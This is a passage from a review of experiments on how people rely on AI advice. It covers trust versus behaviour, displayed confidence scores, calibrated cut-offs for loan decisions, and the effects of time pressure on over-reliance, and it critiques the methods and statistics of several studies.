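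People's trust in automation often correlates only weakly with how much they depend on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both and describes the average correlation across people as "quite low". Love and colleagues cite one study, by Yu and colleagues, that found a strong relationship, and two that did not. In work by Wiegmann and colleagues, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. This result bears more directly on confidence thresholds than most trust research does, because participants judged how often the aid was right rather than how they felt about it. Schmitt and colleagues had people answer comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and found such large differences between reported trust and behaviour that they coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

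People's preferences between advisers can be just as uninformative. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies in which people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether or how they used the advice. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets suspect that this kind of difference between preference and use explains a contradiction in the literature. In some forecasting experiments, people favour algorithms until they get feedback on the results and then favour human judgement. In others, they do the reverse. The first set mostly asked people which forecast they preferred, while the second measured how far they moved towards advice.

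Trust can affect each person's decisions even when the correlation between trust and reliance across people is low. Suppose one commander rates their trust at 4 out of 5 and accepts half the advice, while another rates it at 3 and accepts 70%. The commander who reports more trust accepts less advice, yet each might accept less than they do now after losing some trust. People also use rating scales differently and differ in self-confidence. Lee's model of the pasteurization plant operators allowed for self-confidence and individual biases, which a questionnaire about trust alone leaves out.

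### Whether asking changes the answer

In studies that measure behaviour as well as giving questionnaires, answering questions about trust might make people think harder about whether to trust the adviser, and so change what they do next. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Asking people for a threshold before a task could therefore bring their behaviour closer to their answer and hide a gap between the two that would exist in ordinary use.

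*Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filling in a trust questionnaire affects how people use an AI. In the experiment, 149 people made decisions about patterns of shapes with AI help. They filled in a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither the questionnaire's timing nor its length changed how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took. Trust again correlated only weakly with behaviour, but participants' dependence on the AI did match the level of reliability stated in the instructions.

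This is reassuring for researchers who want to ask about trust before a task, but an experiment with about 75 people on each side of a comparison will probably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation and often miss a smaller one. The result may also not apply to questions that ask people how much confidence they need. Someone who has just written "90%" may hesitate to accept the next recommendation scored 70%, while agreeing with a statement about trust doesn't commit them to a specific threshold.

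### The same people, measured two ways

Different measures of the same attitude can also produce opposite results for the same group. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 online workers to judge, with AI advice, whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured their attitude to risk in two ways. A ten-item personality scale, which asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I avoid dangerous situations," classed 65% as risk-loving. A set of choices between gambles, with a bonus at stake, classed 70% as risk-averse. If both figures cover the whole group, at least 35% were risk-loving on the first measure and risk-averse on the second.

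The gambling task, which the economists Holt and Laury devised, infers a person's threshold from their choices instead of asking them to name it. In its standard form, participants make ten choices between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger amount in either gamble rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who only wants the highest average payment should switch to the riskier gamble once that chance passes about 45%. Someone who waits until 70% is risk-averse, and the chance at which they switch is their revealed threshold for taking a risk.

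The two results need not contradict each other, because the personality scale is about danger in general and the gambles are about a few dollars. A person might enjoy rock climbing and still take the safe $1.60. Participants who scored as more risk-averse on either measure were less likely to switch to right advice after a wrong first answer. Neither measure predicted how often people stuck to a right answer when the advice was wrong. So a threshold for relying on AI advice taken from a questionnaire could differ from one inferred from choices because they measure different things, even if everyone had answered honestly.

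In this experiment, participants who reported more trust in the adviser were less likely to switch to correct advice and more likely to resist wrong advice. Both patterns are the reverse of those among the dermatologists. One possible reason is that Haduong and Smith, too, asked about trust after the task. Ten participants said they began to rely on the AI after it agreed with their first few judgments. People whose answers usually matched the advice may have come to trust it without often having to change their minds.

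### Paying people for accurate answers

Economists often try to make self-reports more honest by attaching money to them. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered a trial at Clemson University that does this for AI advice. They planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in images like the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to block bots. Each would complete three sets of 30 tasks, with a time limit on every task. In one of the first two sets, they could press one button to see an AI's answer and another to copy it into their response. The AI is right two-thirds of the time.

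A right answer earns $0.25, and a wrong one costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. If leaving a task blank earns and costs nothing, answering makes money on average when the chance of being right exceeds the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. At the smallest penalty, that threshold is 0.125/(0.25 + 0.125), or 33%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even accuracy | Average earnings per task from copying the AI | Value of the AI over 30 tasks to someone who is right 60% of the time |
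|---|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | 33% | 12.5 cents | $0.75 |
| $0.25 | 50% | 8.3 cents | $1.00 |
| $0.375 | 60% | 4.2 cents | $1.25 |

In all three groups, copying the AI is better than leaving a task blank. The last column instead compares copying with answering all 30 tasks alone. By that comparison, the AI is worth more as the penalty grows, because copying it avoids some costly mistakes the participant would make alone. Someone who is right 70% of the time would lose money by copying every answer, but might still pay for the AI if it saved time or helped with the hardest images.

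Chupak and colleagues ask participants how accurate they think the AI is, and pay them according to a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Participants spread tokens over a range of possible accuracies, but a simpler case shows why the rule rewards honesty. Suppose someone reports a probability q that the AI's next answer is right, and receives 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. A person who believes the chance is 60% expects 0.76 from reporting 60% and only 0.67 from reporting 90%, so exaggerating lowers their expected payment. The rule works less well for people who dislike risk, because they can make their payment more predictable by moving their report towards 50%. If online workers are as cautious with small sums as the gambling task suggested, some reports will be distorted in this way.

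Before the last set of tasks, participants state the most they would pay for access to the AI. The computer then draws a price at random between $0.05 and $1.05. Those who offered at least that much pay the drawn price and get the AI, while the rest work without it. Since the offer does not affect the price, participants have no reason to misstate what the AI is worth to them. Someone who values it at 80 cents but offers 60 would miss a worthwhile purchase if the price were 70. If they offered a dollar, they might have to pay 90 cents for something worth 80.

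These measures make it possible to compare each person's beliefs with their behaviour. A participant who thinks the AI is right 55% of the time and has no idea of the answer should copy it when the penalty is $0.25 and leave the task blank when it is $0.375. If they copy it at the higher penalty, they are relying on the AI more than their stated belief justifies. The trial also makes one of the AI's first two recommendations right and the other wrong by a single object, in random order. This could show whether an early mistake has a lasting effect on people's beliefs about the AI or their use of it.

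The trial was still under way and had no results when Chupak and colleagues last updated its registry entry in September 2026. It doesn't include a confidence score for each recommendation, so it can't measure a revealed threshold. Researchers could adapt the same idea to do so by asking participants to name a minimum score in advance. The computer would then apply that minimum to some later recommendations, accepting those above it and leaving participants to work out the rest. This would discourage people from naming 95% just to sound careful, because they would have to work out many more answers themselves.

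## Experiments without a deadline: how people respond to displayed confidence

When people have no deadline, they tend to follow advice more often as the adviser displays more confidence in it, and the increase is usually gradual. Their decisions also depend on how sure they are of their own answer and what else they can check. Researchers need this pattern as a baseline to tell whether time pressure lowers the confidence people require in practice.

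### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI adviser. Participants first chose one of five answers. They then saw the AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change theirs. The AI was right on only ten puzzles, but people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% unaided. Random guessing would get 20%.

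On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, with high confidence for a right answer and low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, with low confidence for a right answer and high confidence for a wrong one. The other five had a medium label. Participants' accuracy rose between their first and final answers by 20 percentage points on puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they were more accurate than calibration requires, since even calibrated labels can sometimes mislead.

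Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle in one session. Eight of the 15 high or low labels pointed the right way, hardly better than chance. Participants did not know this, and the labels affected what they did. Fregosi and colleagues measured the harm with two odds ratios. The first is for people who started with a right answer and received wrong advice, and compares how often they ended up wrong with how often they stayed right. The second is for people who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, and compares how often they stayed wrong with how often they ended up right. A ratio below 1 means right final answers were more common than wrong ones.

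| Confidence label | Started right, advice wrong | Started wrong, advice right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Even highly confident wrong advice usually failed to dislodge a right answer, while hesitant right advice usually failed to correct a wrong one.

A confident mistake can leave people worse off than having no adviser, but only if they started with the right answer. When people who started with a wrong answer ignore hesitant but correct advice, they miss a chance to correct it but are no worse off than before. If 26 people in 100 start with the right answer, a confident mistake can spoil at most 26 answers, while a hesitant right answer can waste up to 74 chances to correct one. Among experts who are right 80% of the time, those limits become 80 and 20. An overconfident adviser is therefore a bigger danger to experts than this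 experiment might suggest.

Participants resisted correct advice more when its label was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed when labels and answers did not match. But a misleading label on correct advice was always a low one, so people who discounted low confidence would have produced the same result. Participants did rate the AI as slightly more useful on puzzles with fitting labels (2.21 out of 4, against 2.09), but the confidence level shown made a larger difference (2.48 for high, 1.87 for low).

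Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some differences between labels may be due to the puzzles. That could be why wrong advice did less harm with a medium label than with a low one.

People can respond to confidence labels without becoming more accurate. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. They had up to 25 seconds per mission, so their time was not unlimited. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and took longer to decide. Overall, they were no more accurate than students who saw no labels.

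### When only the score changes

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and varied only its displayed confidence, to separate the effect of the confidence score from the difficulty of the case. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the AI's answer with its confidence score, and answered again. The average score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

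People adopted the advice 40.5% of the time when the adviser was underconfident, 57.0% when its confidence was accurate on average, and 69.6% when it was overconfident. Their accuracy rose by 6.5, 11.9 and 7.2 points respectively. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI's predictions, its confidence scores or its overall capability. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident adviser and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem.

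A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed a 29-point difference in behaviour. People may still have reported their trust accurately, because most participants believed the scores they saw, and someone who believes an adviser's scores will follow it more often when they are higher. Asking people to state a threshold has a similar weakness, because a person who insists on 70% would accept very different amounts of advice from these three advisers, although all of them were right equally often. In a second experiment, telling people about the miscalibration made them rely less on the overconfident adviser, but they also rejected more of its correct advice.

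Clinicians also responded to low confidence scores in Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 28 participants, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked alone on ten images, then with an AI that gave no score, and then on three more sets with probabilities displayed. The AI was 81% accurate. Participants rated their agreement with each suggestion on a five-point scale and gave their own diagnosis if they rated it below 3.

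Compared with the set without scores, a score below 90% lowered agreement by 0.19 points (p = 0.005). A score of 90% or more raised it by 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). Low scores also made clinicians take longer.

Rezaeian and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that doubt matters more to clinicians than reassurance. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between a fall of 0.19 and a rise of 0.11 could be due to chance. The images with low scores were probably harder, and clinicians always saw the set without scores first. The analysis also grouped 55% and 85% together as "low", so we can't tell from it where along the scale clinicians became wary. A fall of 0.19 on a five-point scale may also be too small to change any diagnoses.

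According to the paper's abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and reduced accuracy through over-reliance, but the increase in trust was not significant (p = 0.17). The accuracy figures are also hard to believe, because a drop of 1.5 points with high scores is listed as significant and a drop of 8.7 points with low scores is not. For both to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first. The published table probably pairs the estimates with the wrong p-values, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell with high scores or with low ones.

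### How sure people are of their own answer

People also weigh the advice against their own first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, without a confidence score for that puzzle, and could revise their own. The screen listed the AI's accuracy as about 76%.

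Students and the AI initially disagreed in 206 cases. In these cases, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was 1, but only 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%. Cohen and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact on a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction matches earlier work on advice.

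The 46-point drop is larger than the 29-point difference between the groups that judged city photographs. The scales and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but self-confidence is clearly too important to leave out of a question about thresholds.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the confidence an AI displayed. They measured the confidence of 270 people throughout a task in which participants predicted incomes alone, then with the AI, then alone again. The drift persisted after the AI was removed, but feedback on whether each decision was right reduced it. An adviser that displays high confidence might therefore make people more willing to accept its advice at first, but more attached to their own answers later.

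### A sharp cut-off or a gradual slope

A group's acceptance of advice seems to rise much more gradually with displayed confidence than it would if everyone had the same sharp threshold of 70%. With that threshold, the group would reject nearly all advice scored below 70% and accept nearly all advice above it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed eight factual claims with an AI that judged each one true or false. For each claim, they could use the AI's prediction or say that more research was needed, within a generous limit of five minutes. They used the prediction 62.6% of the time when the AI's certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below.

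This puts the group's revealed threshold near 50%, but the displayed certainty had little effect on whether people used a prediction. They used nearly half of the predictions in the lower band, even though a verdict of "false" with 31% certainty, taken literally, means that the claim is probably true. Whether the AI was right made a bigger difference. Participants used 73.4% of its correct predictions and 35.7% of its wrong ones, because most of them read the evidence for themselves.

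The results for the city photographs support the same conclusion. Scores ranged from 45% to 75% in the first group, 55% to 85% in the second and 65% to 95% in the third. If the scores were evenly spread and everyone had a cut-off of 70%, the groups would have adopted 17%, 50% and 83% of the advice. They actually adopted 40.5%, 57.0% and 69.6%, so the increase from the first group to the third was less than half as large as predicted.

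Acceptance can rise gradually with displayed confidence across a group even if each person has a sharp cut-off. Suppose five people have thresholds of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Three of them would accept advice shown with 75% confidence, and four would accept advice shown with 85%.

One person's responses can also look gradual if they combine the score with what they see for themselves. For example, a commander might follow a recommendation whenever they end up at least 60% sure that it is right. If their own look at the radar doubles the odds that the recommendation is right, a score of 43% is enough. If it halves the odds, they need a score of 75%. (This assumes that their evidence is independent of the AI's.) Over many decisions, the commander will accept some advice at 50% and reject some at 70% without changing the rule.

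Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found something close to this when they asked loan specialists to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying on time and then approve or refuse the loan. Most specialists fairly consistently approved loans when their own final estimate was above 50% and refused them when it was below. But the AI's score moved some specialists' estimates much more than others', so there was no single AI score above which they approved loans.

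Some people seem to use a simple rule. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) on pilots who had to deal with ice forming in flight. The pilots commonly reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This protected them from some errors, but they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

If people combine the score with their own evidence, a deadline could make the slope of their responses steeper without moving the threshold. A commander with no time to look at the radar has only the score to go on, and should accept nearly everything above 60% and reject nearly everything below it.

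A person's threshold probably differs from task to task, because the consequences of an error and the difficulty of checking both vary. Cohen and colleagues found a hint of this in two further experiments, in which some students saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. These students agreed with 75.8% of its right answers on visual puzzles but only 55.0% on verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, although the AI tended to show more confidence on the verbal questions. It often gave one verbal answer a very high probability, even when that answer was wrong, while on the visual puzzles it often spread its probability over several answers.

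This does not prove that anyone's threshold moved, because the groups were made up of different students, with 20 in each, and the two tasks used different AI models. A proper test would show the same people the same range of scores in both tasks, with enough decisions at each score to locate each person's threshold.

### Setting the cut-off for the operator

A designer can calculate the cut-off and show people only whether the score is above it, instead of showing the score and leaving them to judge how high is high enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each assessed real past applications under five conditions in random order, making ten decisions in each with no time limit. They earned $0.10 for approving someone who had repaid on time or refusing someone who had not.

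The calculated cut-off, like the break-even accuracy in the object-counting trial, depends on how much each mistake costs. The specialists lost the same bonus for either mistake, so the cut-off was 50%. If approving a bad loan cost three times as much as rejecting a good one, the cut-off would be 75%.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
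| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI at a cut-off of 50% would have been right 82% of the time. The signal with that cut-off closed about a third of the gap between specialists' accuracy with the full score and the AI's own accuracy. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the signal, about three seconds less than with the full score.

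Less information led to better decisions because specialists gave their own reading of the application too much weight. Suppose a specialist is inclined to refuse two applicants, one with a score of 55 and one with 95. The 55 is too low to change the specialist's mind, although they should approve the loan. With the coarse signal, the specialist sees "Yes, above 50" for both applicants. This is more persuasive than a bare 55 because it covers many strong applicants as well as marginal ones. But it is less persuasive than a 95, so the specialist may wrongly refuse the stronger applicant. In this experiment the coarse signal still improved decisions overall, mainly because specialists refused fewer people who would have repaid.

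The position of the cut-off matters. "No, below 70" puts an applicant with a score of 65, whom the specialist should approve, in the same group as one with a score of 10. It helps not to leave the choice of cut-off to the specialist. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked specialists which cut-off they would like the AI to use, many chose one above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that loan specialists learn to look for clearly good borrowers, which would make a high bar feel natural. The experiment did not test people with the cut-offs they had chosen, but the signal with a cut-off of 70 did no better than no AI.

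These preferred cut-offs are higher than the 50% at which specialists actually approved loans, but they applied to the AI's score, while the 50% applied to the specialist's own estimate after also reading the application. Someone could therefore want a "yes" only above 70 and still sensibly approve an applicant with a score of 55 whose application looked sound. The 50% threshold was correct given how the specialists were paid. Their main problem was that the AI's score moved their estimates too little, and a calculated signal leaves them with less of the work of weighing that score.

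Specialists could still overrule the signal, and often did. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a signal with a cut-off, and 35 chose no AI.

One cut-off may not suit everyone, either. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to predict how well each specialist would do with each signal. The predictions suggested that 45% would do better with a cut-off of 30 or 70, and that giving everyone their best signal would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. They had not yet tested this on new decisions, and they had fewer than ten usable decisions per specialist in each condition to fit the model.

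The experiment also favoured the coarse signal because the AI had all the information the specialists had, so their own judgement added nothing to its score. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant, or a commander who can see something the sensors have missed, may have good reason to overrule a score of 51 but not one of 95. They cannot tell those scores apart if the signal shows only "above 50".

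## Experiments with a deadline: what time pressure does to reliance

Time pressure usually makes people decide faster, but it does not always make them follow advice more often. When the advice comes with the problem, hurried people tend to follow it more often, including when it is wrong. When people have to give their own answer first, a time limit can make them switch to the advice more or less often, or make them worse at judging when to switch.

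### When the advice arrives with the problem

Reliance rose most clearly in the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues. Each alien had several symptoms, and a list of rules linked symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5, and any other scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It named a symptom that supported its choice but showed no confidence score.

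In the larger of two experiments, 316 online workers treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Only some of them saw the 60-second timer on each puzzle. Everyone received $7, and the top performer in each condition won another $3. In the table, over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people's answers matched.

| | Average score: no timer, timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer, timer | Over-reliance: no timer, timer |
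|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Answer first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| Random mixture of the three | 0.73, 0.73 | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

Over-reliance rose by 18 points among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). This may be because the puzzles make it quicker to check that a recommended medicine is acceptable, which takes a rule or two, than to check that it is the best, which requires comparing it with the alternatives. Someone watching a timer may do only the first check. Swaroop and colleagues favour anchoring as the explanation. Separate rates for inferior and wrong advice would help to decide between the two explanations, because people who check only whether a medicine is acceptable should still catch most of the wrong ones, but Swaroop and colleagues combined them in a single rate.

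Part of the rise may be coincidence rather than reliance, since haste also made people without an AI choose more inferior and wrong medicines.

The extra over-reliance did little harm. About 40% of recommendations were inferior or wrong, so a rise of 18 percentage points affected about seven puzzles in 100, and an inferior medicine still scored 0.5. The average score fell by only 0.03, while the time per puzzle almost halved. At those speeds, a person could treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the timer, for a total score of roughly 12, and 29 with it, for roughly 22.

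People also had more reason to rely on the AI adviser under time pressure. The AI's average score stayed at 0.70, while the score of people working alone fell from 0.66 to 0.51. People under time pressure who saw the advice first scored 0.74, slightly more than they would have scored by copying every recommendation. That lead came from the half who over-relied least, and the other half did not significantly outscore the AI.

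People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten as well, with or without the timer. Before the task, participants answered questions about their personality and how well they perform under time pressure, but none of these answers significantly predicted who would over-rely.

Experts may also rely on advice more when they are hurried, although the evidence is thinner. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 volunteers who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The participants assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.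 The image blurred after seven and a half seconds, but participants could still answer late.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice, which divides how far each expert moved from their first estimate by the sum of that movement and the distance remaining between their final estimate and the AI's. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

This rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in only one direction, and got p = 0.005. A two-tailed test would give about 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is roughly 0.02 to 0.10.

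The measure also counts changes the AI didn't cause. An expert who first said 40% might say 30% two weeks later because these estimates are hard to repeat. If the AI suggested 60%, the expert would have moved away from the advice but would still score 0.25 for alignment with it. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the countdown could have raised the average score without increasing the advice's influence.

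Experts' confidence in their own final estimates barely changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. From these ratings alone, the deadline would have appeared to make no difference. The ratings also don't measure how confident the experts wanted the AI to be.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They examined cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all above the correct value or all below it. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's figure without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. They concluded that time pressure had weakened the bias.

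But these numbers may just reflect the increase in reliance. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's figure, whether or not it is close to their own, would produce a slope of 0.65, and someone who always moves 44% of the way would produce 0.56, even though neither favours advice that supports their first view. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis, in which experts gave the AI's figure more weight when it was close to their own estimate (0.60, against 0.43 when it was further away). They did not report this analysis separately for hurried and unhurried decisions, so it is unclear whether time pressure changed confirmation bias.

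### When people answer first

A deadline can instead reduce reliance on an AI when people have already committed to an answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately varied the time people had to give a first answer and the time they then had to weigh an AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task.

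Participants generally stuck to their first answers, which may explain why a short final phase reduced reliance. Changing an answer means reconsidering the problem, which takes time. A shorter first phase could instead increase reliance, by leaving people with a worse answer that they are more willing to give up. How much worse probably depends on the task, since a quick glance at a crowd gives a usable estimate of its size, but a half-solved spatial puzzle may give no answer at all.

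Deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to reduce agreement with it even without a deadline. Fogliato et al. (2022) had people identify findings in X-ray images. Some saw the AI's inferences from the start, and others saw them only after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

In the answer-first version of the alien puzzles, the timer covered both phases, so pressure in the first phase may have encouraged switching while pressure in the second discouraged it. Over-reliance rose from 36% to 44%, which could be due to chance. The results of Swaroop and colleagues also don't establish that the timer has a larger effect when advice comes first. Over-reliance rose ten points more in the advice-first group than in the answer-first group, but that difference has a standard error of about nine points.

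Haduong and Smith also asked for an answer before showing the advice in their hotel-review experiment with 302 people. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes, in random order. The ordinary scheme paid $0.50 for every right answer. The timed scheme paid $0.50 for a right answer only if it came within 30 seconds. The other scheme paid $0.50 for a right answer and deducted $0.80 for a wrong one. The AI was right on half of the reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw highlights on the words that counted for or against it, and the last group read a short explanation by ChatGPT.

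Under the time limit, people in both groups that received explanations switched to right advice less often after a wrong first answer, and kept a right first answer less often when the advice was wrong. Both decreases were statistically significant only in the ChatGPT group. People in the group without explanations followed right advice about as often as without the limit, but resisted wrong advice less often.

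Under a deadline, people accepted right advice less often and also resisted wrong advice less often, so they must have become worse at choosing when to switch. If only their overall reliance on the AI had changed, one rate would have risen and the other fallen. Suppose a group disagrees with 100 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. With no deadline, they switch to 45 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. With a deadline, they switch to 36 of the right ones and 34 of the wrong ones. They switch 70 times under each condition, but their right final answers fall from 120 to 102.

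The two rates also show how much people's switching depends on whether the advice is right. If it doesn't depend on that at all, the rates add up to 100% on average. Someone who always copies the AI takes all of the right advice and resists none of the wrong advice, someone who never switches does the opposite, and someone who tosses a coin gets 50% on both. A hurried group in which some people always copy the AI and the rest never switch can therefore do worse on both rates than a group that weighs the advice.

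Some participants copied the AI's decisions. One said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit stressed people into relying more on the AI. But copying alone would have led people to take more correct advice, so others must have switched less often when they should have.

Participants took about 20 seconds per review in the timed scheme and 30 seconds in the other two. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse decisions to rushing, because people left a third of their time unused on average. But the limit was tight for longer reviews. Reviews ran from 45 to 120 words, and they asked ChatGPT for explanations of up to 50 words. At four words a second, the longest review and explanation together would take over 40 seconds to read.

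This may be why the deadline hurt the ChatGPT group most. Without a deadline, ChatGPT's explanations had improved both rates, even though it wrote them to justify whatever verdict it was given. An unconvincing justification could have helped people notice that the verdict was wrong, but only if they had time to read it and compare it with the review.

### Effects that outlast the timer

In their other experiment, Swaroop and colleagues tried to compare the same people with and without time pressure. The 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with a timer in every other block. When advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

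The difference was probably small because people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. Participants who began without a timer worked more slowly in that first block than in their later untimed block, when they behaved much as they did under time pressure. A comparison of the two experiments also suggests this.

| When advice came first | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
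|---|---|---|
| Never saw a timer | 76 | 41% |
| Timer in alternate blocks, untimed puzzles | 48 | 51% |
| Timer in alternate blocks, timed puzzles | 39 | 56% |
| Always saw a timer | 41 | 59% |

The timed results are nearly the same in both experiments, but the untimed results differ. In untimed blocks, people who also worked with a timer were much faster and over-relied on the AI more than people who never saw a timer.

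Swaroop and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people learned to solve the puzzles quickly under the timer and kept the habit. Participants received no feedback on their answers during the main task, so someone who had hurried through a block had no sign that they should slow down. But practice alone could have made people faster, and a five-minute block may feel more urgent than a 20-minute one. A group that worked through four untimed blocks would show how much of the change came from practice and short blocks.

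This carry-over complicates research on stated and revealed thresholds, which requires choices from the same person with little time to decide and with more. Alternating between the two conditions can hide the effect of the deadline. Randomising the order does not solve the problem, because the timer still influences people who make the timed decisions first when they move on to the untimed ones.

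Whether people face time pressure first or later may also affect how they feel about their own work. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 computing students help an AI play Pac-Man, with a book as the prize for the highest scorer. The AI controlled the game and occasionally asked the student which way to go. Each student played two five-minute rounds, one with no time limit on replies and one in which the AI ignored replies that took longer than five seconds.

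After playing both rounds, the 30 students said whether they agreed that their self-confidence had fallen. Of the 15 who began with the unlimited round, none agreed and 12 disagreed. Of the 15 who began with the five-second limit, eight agreed and four disagreed. The difference therefore comes from the order of the rounds and not from the time limit alone. Shajari and colleagues suggest that an unhurried start lets people see what they contribute.

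The students' trust in the AI did not follow the same pattern. At the end, 10 students in the group that started without a time limit and 11 in the group that started with one said they trusted it. The students gave advice instead of receiving it, so the experiment did not measure reliance. If a rushed introduction also lowers self-confidence when an AI gives the advice, people might switch to its answers more often, as the puzzle-solving students did when they were less sure of their own.

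Testing conditions in a fixed order also makes results hard to interpret. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, people played a game about trusting others and received advice from either ChatGPT or another participant. Neither time limits nor the source of the advice significantly affected how often they took it. But the time limits always came in the second block, so practice in the first could have made up for the lost time, and people may have kept the habits they formed when unhurried. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether time pressure affects reliance on language models.

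### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | When advice appears | Time limit | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | With the puzzle | 60 seconds, no penalty | More over-reliance |
| Swaroop and colleagues, answer first | After a first answer | 60 seconds, then 20, no penalty | Small, uncertain rise in over-reliance |
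| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image, two weeks after a first estimate | 10 seconds, image blurs | Slightly closer alignment with advice |
| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | Separate limits before and after advice | Less reliance when the final phase is short; otherwise depends on the task |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | 30 seconds, no bonus if late | Worse choices about when to switch, especially with explanations |

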